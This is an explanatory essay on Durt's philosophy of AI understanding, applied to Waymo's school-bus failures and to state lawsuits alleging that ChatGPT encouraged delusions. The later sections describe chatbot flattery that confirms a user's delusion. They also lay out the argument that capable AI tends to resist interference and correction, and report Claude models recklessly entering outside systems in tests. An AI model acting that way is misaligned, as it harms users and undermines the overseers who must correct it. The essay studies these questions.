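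In a later preprint, *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Froese argues that the success of LLMs leaves his colleagues with a dilemma. Either LLMs make sense of things in their own right, without a living body, or competence with language does not require sense-making. Durt takes the second option, as Froese did in 2023, but Froese now rejects it. He argues that claims that no AI comes close to grasping relevance relied heavily on the failures of earlier systems, and that LLMs have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge. If a system with no perspective can talk this well, it is also unclear what experience contributes to human speech. People who hold that lived experience pervades human thought would hardly want to conclude that it contributes nothing. Froese therefore proposes that LLMs are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body.

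This is a serious argument, because it rests on a prediction that sceptics made and that failed. Durt's best answer is in the paper he co-wrote with Froese. An LLM's competence does depend on sense-making, but the sense-making was done by the people who wrote its training text. Their experience shaped that text before the model was trained on it, just as the shehnai player performed before anyone played the record. So a model's fluency gives no reason to think that experience contributes nothing to human speech. The answer is convincing as long as a model's abilities can plausibly come from what people wrote. It is weaker where developers train models by trial and error on tasks, rewarding whatever works, because some of the competence then doesn't come from anything people wrote.

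Other enactive researchers still hold the older view. *Large Models of What?* (2024) compares LLMs to aircraft, which engineers build without using what animals use to fly. This comparison could weaken the sceptical case, since aircraft do fly. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) contrasts conversation between people, in which each takes up the other's words and may change through them, with a "susceptive" kind of sense-making, in which a person talks with an LLM that is not autonomous. On the usual enactive definition, an LLM is not a sense-maker because it doesn't have to keep itself going. Froese wants to reopen the definition and ask which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. If he drops the requirement that a sense-maker have a stake in staying alive, he needs to explain what makes anything matter to an LLM. Without that explanation, his sense-maker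 may differ from Durt's system mostly in name.

### Can training tie a model to the world?

Philosophers who work on grounding have a different objection to Durt's position, one that doesn't depend on a claim about sense-making. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the original problem in 1990. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese, so the learner never connects the symbols to the things they refer to. Bender and Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. They expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that LLMs give plausible answers to such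 questions, so in their retelling the castaways may never notice the substitution.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that a model's internal states can nevertheless be about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. The version published in 2026 sets two conditions. A state must carry information about something, possibly through a long causal chain, and it must have been selected because it carries that information.

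People who had heard shehnais wrote about them, so the texts carry information about the instruments, and an internal state of the model can carry it too, through the texts. Developers then train the model to give accurate answers. If the state survives this training because it helps the model produce true statements about shehnais, such as that they have reeds, then on this theory its function is to carry information about shehnais. When the state leads the model to answer that a shehnai has strings, it misrepresents them. Whether the state succeeds therefore depends on the instruments themselves and not only on words.

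Coelho Mollo and Millière say that none of this shows that a model understands anything. Durt could therefore accept their conclusion and still deny that models understand, but he would have to give up his claim that data mean something only where someone interprets them, which was the point of the Mount Everest example. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least make the "garb" of data less dependent on a reader than Durt supposes.

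An objection in Durt's spirit is that people decide what counts as success in training, so the meaning still comes from them. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on a summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, remarks that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until it guides behaviour successfully. But the origin of a selection pressure may not matter much. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to pay attention to sheep, and that attention still belongs to the dogs. However, dogs could already notice things before any shepherd took an interest in them, which weakens the comparison.

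### Sensors, robots and more co-text

Durt argued in 2022 that a camera and a pair of arms would not give a model the world it lacks, and so would not settle the dispute, because a robot still relates to the lifeworld only through data. In 2025 he made the stronger claim that sensors and motors would give an LLM only more co-text, and that it would make no fundamental difference to the model whether the data came from a sensor or were synthetic.

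Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree. They think that a language model added to a robot to turn spoken orders into commands gains no new connection to the world. But they see a difference in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of Physical Intelligence, whose developers train perception and action together. In these systems, some internal states persist because they help the robot produce particular outcomes. Synthetic data could matter a lot in such training, since a robot that has learned to handle plates in an inaccurate simulation may drop real ones.

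Durt can reply that the broken plate reaches the robot as more numbers. But a human brain also receives only nerve impulses, and nobody concludes that people have no access to plates. Durt would answer that people *experience* the plate. That may be true, but then the remark about co-text depends on the premise that computation cannot amount to experience, and anyone who doubts that premise has no reason to accept the remark.

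Researchers can test some of this by looking inside a model for states that track the world, altering them and checking whether the output changes as expected. Defays (2026) describes a well-known case in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*. Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it about the board or the rules, and found that it had learned to encode the state of the board and use this to predict moves. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only parrot text. Durt could readily accept the result, however, because the position on an Othello board follows from the list of moves, and so from co-text. A better test would compare two models trained on the same text, one of which had also learned by handling objects with a robot, and look for states that track what the text leaves out, such as how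 slippery a particular wet plate is. If altering those states changed the robot's grip in the predicted way, the case for grounding would be much stronger.

Tests of what a model can report are less useful here. In *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models* (2025), Hollander asked LLMs to rate words for their links to the senses and to bodily action, as people had done, and concluded that the models struggled. A better score would show that written language records more of bodily life than one might expect, which bears on how far co-text can compensate for context. But it would not help decide between Durt and Froese, since both expect competent behaviour. Froese needs evidence that something matters to a model on its own account, beyond the goals its developers trained into it, and researchers would first have to agree on what counts as such evidence.

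Durt allows that behaviour can be perfect without understanding, so no behaviour could count against his in-principle claim. The 2023 argument is more open to counterevidence. If models became good at things for which human writing offers no patterns, those patterns would no longer be the better explanation of the models' abilities.

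## What the argument implies for responsible AI

Durt wrote his chapter for a handbook of responsible AI, but he discusses responsibility only at the beginning and the end. He concludes that people must distinguish the ways humans, AI, data and the lifeworld are related before they can judge prudently what AI makes possible and where it is dangerous. They also need these distinctions to envision responsible uses in which humans and technology work with rather than against each other.

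Durt draws no other practical conclusion. He names no duties, does not say who should answer for harm that an AI system causes, and proposes no test that a system should pass before people rely on it. He does make a few practical remarks in the course of his argument. For example, he thinks that comparing AI with humans has damaged AI research, because it makes success look very close at some times and out of reach at others. Enthusiasm then gives way to disappointment and funding dries up, which researchers call an AI winter.

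"Precondition" is probably too strong a word, since regulators judge cars and medicines without an agreed theory of what either is. But with a wrong concept, people can look for the cause of a problem in the wrong place, for instance inside a machine when the cause is how people have arranged to work with it. Whether Durt's concept would help them look in a better place depends on how well it works in actual cases.

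### Noller's advice

The Munich philosopher Jörg Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, cites Durt's chapter and draws further advice from a related view. The 4E approach holds that thinking is embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, meaning that it depends on the body and its surroundings, arises in dealing with the world, and can include tools such as a notebook. Like Durt, Noller rejects the choice between AI as a mere tool and AI as an artificial agent, but he goes further by treating AI as part of human agency. For example, someone who drafts a difficult letter with a chatbot may find that its suggestions change what she wants to say, not only how she says it.

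Noller grants that a language model has no aims of its own, and compares it to architecture and public institutions, which also shape what people can do. Durt attributes understanding to the people in the wider system, whereas Noller locates meaning in patterns of interaction between people and their technology, so Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics becomes "less decisive".

He advises people who curate training data to consider the social practices it came from, because the data reflects human purposes and biases. Designers should treat a system as a participant in what its users do. Those who govern AI should regulate the relations between humans, data and algorithms, and those who evaluate it should ask how it fits into people's lives as well as how it performs in isolation. Noller also wants courses on AI to combine technical, ethical and phenomenological teaching. Most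 of this advice is too general for an engineer to act on, but the advice on evaluation is specific enough to try out on a case.

Noller also takes up Haraldsen's idea of "economic agency", which is that writing and the arts of memory mostly served the aims of those who practised them, while many digital systems serve a company whose interests differ from the user's. Durt's four-part diagram leaves out this difference because "humans" are a single part. That part includes both the company that profits from a system and the person who confides in it, although they may want opposite things.

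Noller is less helpful on responsibility. He holds that it cannot lie solely with the user or the designer and must be understood as emerging from "the entire ecology of interaction". That is a reasonable description of how things go wrong, but an injured person can only sue particular people or organizations. Courts can divide liability among several parties, which is consistent with Noller's view, but he does not explain how to divide it.

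### Driverless cars and school buses

This report applies Durt's account to school buses, a case that neither Durt nor Noller discusses. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

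In October 2025 the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had probably been other such incidents. The Austin school district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, and the district later raised the count to 20. Schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

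Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Engineers had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. With this software, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over making way for it, and in December it filed a formal recall. It declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

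The filing illustrates Durt's complaint that people mix the object and subject conceptions. Waymo describes the software as defective equipment but also writes that the software "reasoned that it should proceed".

In terms of the diagram, the failure lay between humans and AI and concerned something that belongs to the lifeworld. The link from the street through the cameras to the data seems to have worked well enough, since the cars were already stopping for the buses. People had put two sensible conventions into the software, making way for buses and waiting for children. A driver knows without thinking about it that a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to get past anyone, but the engineers had not made sure that the software would prioritize the two conventions correctly after the change in August. An engineer could have caught the failure without Durt's wider system by putting the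 car in front of a stopped school bus, in simulation or on a test track, and waiting long enough.

An incident two months after the update is harder to catch that way. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes it in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus.

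Durt's account explains why Waymo would want a person involved, since only a person can understand what the lights mean. But the assistant got it wrong. She was in another state and presumably saw the street on a screen, so she too had only data to go on. Including a person who can understand does not guarantee that she will understand a particular scene.

A test of the car alone would have counted its stop as a success. To find this failure, Waymo would have had to test the car and the assistant together, including what the assistant can see, how much time she has, and whether a single "No" should be enough to send a car past flashing lights. Noller's advice on evaluation amounts to this in practice, and the diagram is a decent checklist for it. But the diagram does not show which link failed or who is to blame, and the accident investigators identified the remote assistant's involvement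 without using phenomenology.

NHTSA has not yet settled whether the remedy was adequate. It began examining the question in November 2026, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported that the update was complete. The inquiry is not a finding against the company, and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles that month over two other problems, one of which was that cars did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. This looks similar to the school-bus problem. A raised hand and a stop arm both require a driver to wait until someone lifts the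 requirement, and some of the cars stopped but then left too early.

Waymo told a local television station that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That is a very large benefit, and any fair judgement of the cars has to include it. But crash figures leave out a kind of harm that Durt's account helps us see. Children step off a bus and into the road because they count on everyone to stop. A car that drives past makes it less reasonable for them to do so, even if its sensors would have kept it from hitting anyone. In Durt's terms, it has changed the lifeworld for the worse. The five human drivers in Austin also drove past, so the convention was already weak.

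### Chatbots and delusions

The second case, again not Durt's, concerns people who talk to chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

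Durt's warning about projected understanding applies most directly to the delusions. Suppose a woman suspects that a radio presenter is sending her private messages. She types out her evidence, and the chatbot replies with praise for noticing what others have missed. She takes the reply as a second opinion from someone who has considered the evidence and agrees with her. On Durt's account, only the woman has considered the evidence, and the reply restates her own idea in better prose.

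She is also in a worse position than the evaluator in the Turing Test, who knows that she has to judge and can compare the machine with a real person. Telling her that she is talking to software may not help much, since the Google employee knew this and still thought LaMDA was sentient. If Durt is right, it would be more useful to tell her that the model's agreement is no evidence for her suspicion, or better still to train the model not to agree in such cases. Testing a chatbot for this danger would require tracking how a person's beliefs change over a long exchange, because a reply that looks merely kind on its own may be the twentieth in a row to confirm the same idea.

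This explanation has limits. Bad medical advice can hurt a person who is sure that the machine understands nothing, just as a misprinted leaflet can. Flatterers and cult leaders also encourage delusions, and they understand what they are doing, so a chatbot's lack of understanding cannot be all that makes it harmful. A company could also use Durt's account as an excuse, arguing that if the user supplied the meaning, then perhaps the delusion was her own doing. This excuse is weak, because people so readily see a mind behind fluent text that a developer can expect them to and can design for it. Noller's point about companies' interests matters here, because a reply that keeps a user talking may be good for the company and bad for her. These arguments don't decide the lawsuits, which depend largely on how safe the product was and what OpenAI told the public about it.

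In 2022, Durt claimed that AI can change meaning and experience without consciousness or will. This leads naturally to the subject of manipulation, which he has since discussed in chapters published in German in 2024 and 2026. A manipulator ordinarily wants something from the person he manipulates. If a chatbot wants nothing, then either someone at the company is the manipulator, or a conversation can mislead a person even though nobody was trying to mislead her. The second possibility seems more troubling because there may be no bad intention to discover.

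### Forecasts of superhuman AI

Durt is most dismissive of superhuman AI. He cites Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045, Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the end of the "human era", and a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, answered by 170 of the 549 people invited. Durt objects that people use such estimates to justify fantasies of salvation or alarmist warnings of the end of humanity. He writes that the concept of AI behind them "has more to do with science fiction than actual AI science".

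Durt's main reason is that the forecasters imagine AI as a conscious subject with a will of its own. He adds that, without a computational account of intelligence, predicting a precise year only makes speculation look like calculation.

The first reason doesn't address the arguments that have most influenced research on AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), eight years before Durt's chapter, Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance and left open whether such a system would have any experience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the concern is competence, not consciousness. Their argument goes roughly as follows. Developers build a system that is very good at bringing about some result, but the result differs a little from what people want, because people find it hard to specify what they want. Almost any result is easier to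 reach if the system keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference, so a system that is good enough at reaching its result will tend to secure these things. If it is also more capable than the people who try to correct it, they may fail. This argument includes no premise about experience, understanding or a will in Durt's sense, and a system can pursue a result without wanting it, as a heat-seeking missile does when it follows an aircraft through its turns.

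Durt could answer that calling something a system's "goal" reintroduces the subject, since a goal belongs to someone who cares about it. But the argument works just as well without the word, because it requires only a system that keeps producing the same kind of result when obstacles change. Durt cannot easily deny that such a system could exist. He holds that a solution can be intelligent even if nobody understood the problem, and if so, a solution nobody understood can also be dangerous. The wider system offers little protection, since AI may depend on people for the meaning of what it does without depending on them to do it.

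Durt's second reason still counts against anyone who names a year with great confidence, but it was stronger in 2022 than it is now. He also thought it odd to expect general intelligence from engineers who could not explain how intelligence works, and engineers have since built systems with very broad abilities without such an explanation.

By late 2026 AI systems were carrying out long tasks on their own and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly when they entered real outside systems during tests.

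Such incidents fall far short of human extinction and don't show how likely it is. But they fit the risk argument better than they fit Durt's dismissal of it, because the models caused trouble by pursuing a task capably, and whether they experienced anything made no difference to the companies whose systems they entered. Durt's warning remains useful to anyone tempted to read a longing for freedom into these events. It should equally caution anyone who plans to worry only when a machine shows signs of consciousness, since that person is also treating AI as a subject.
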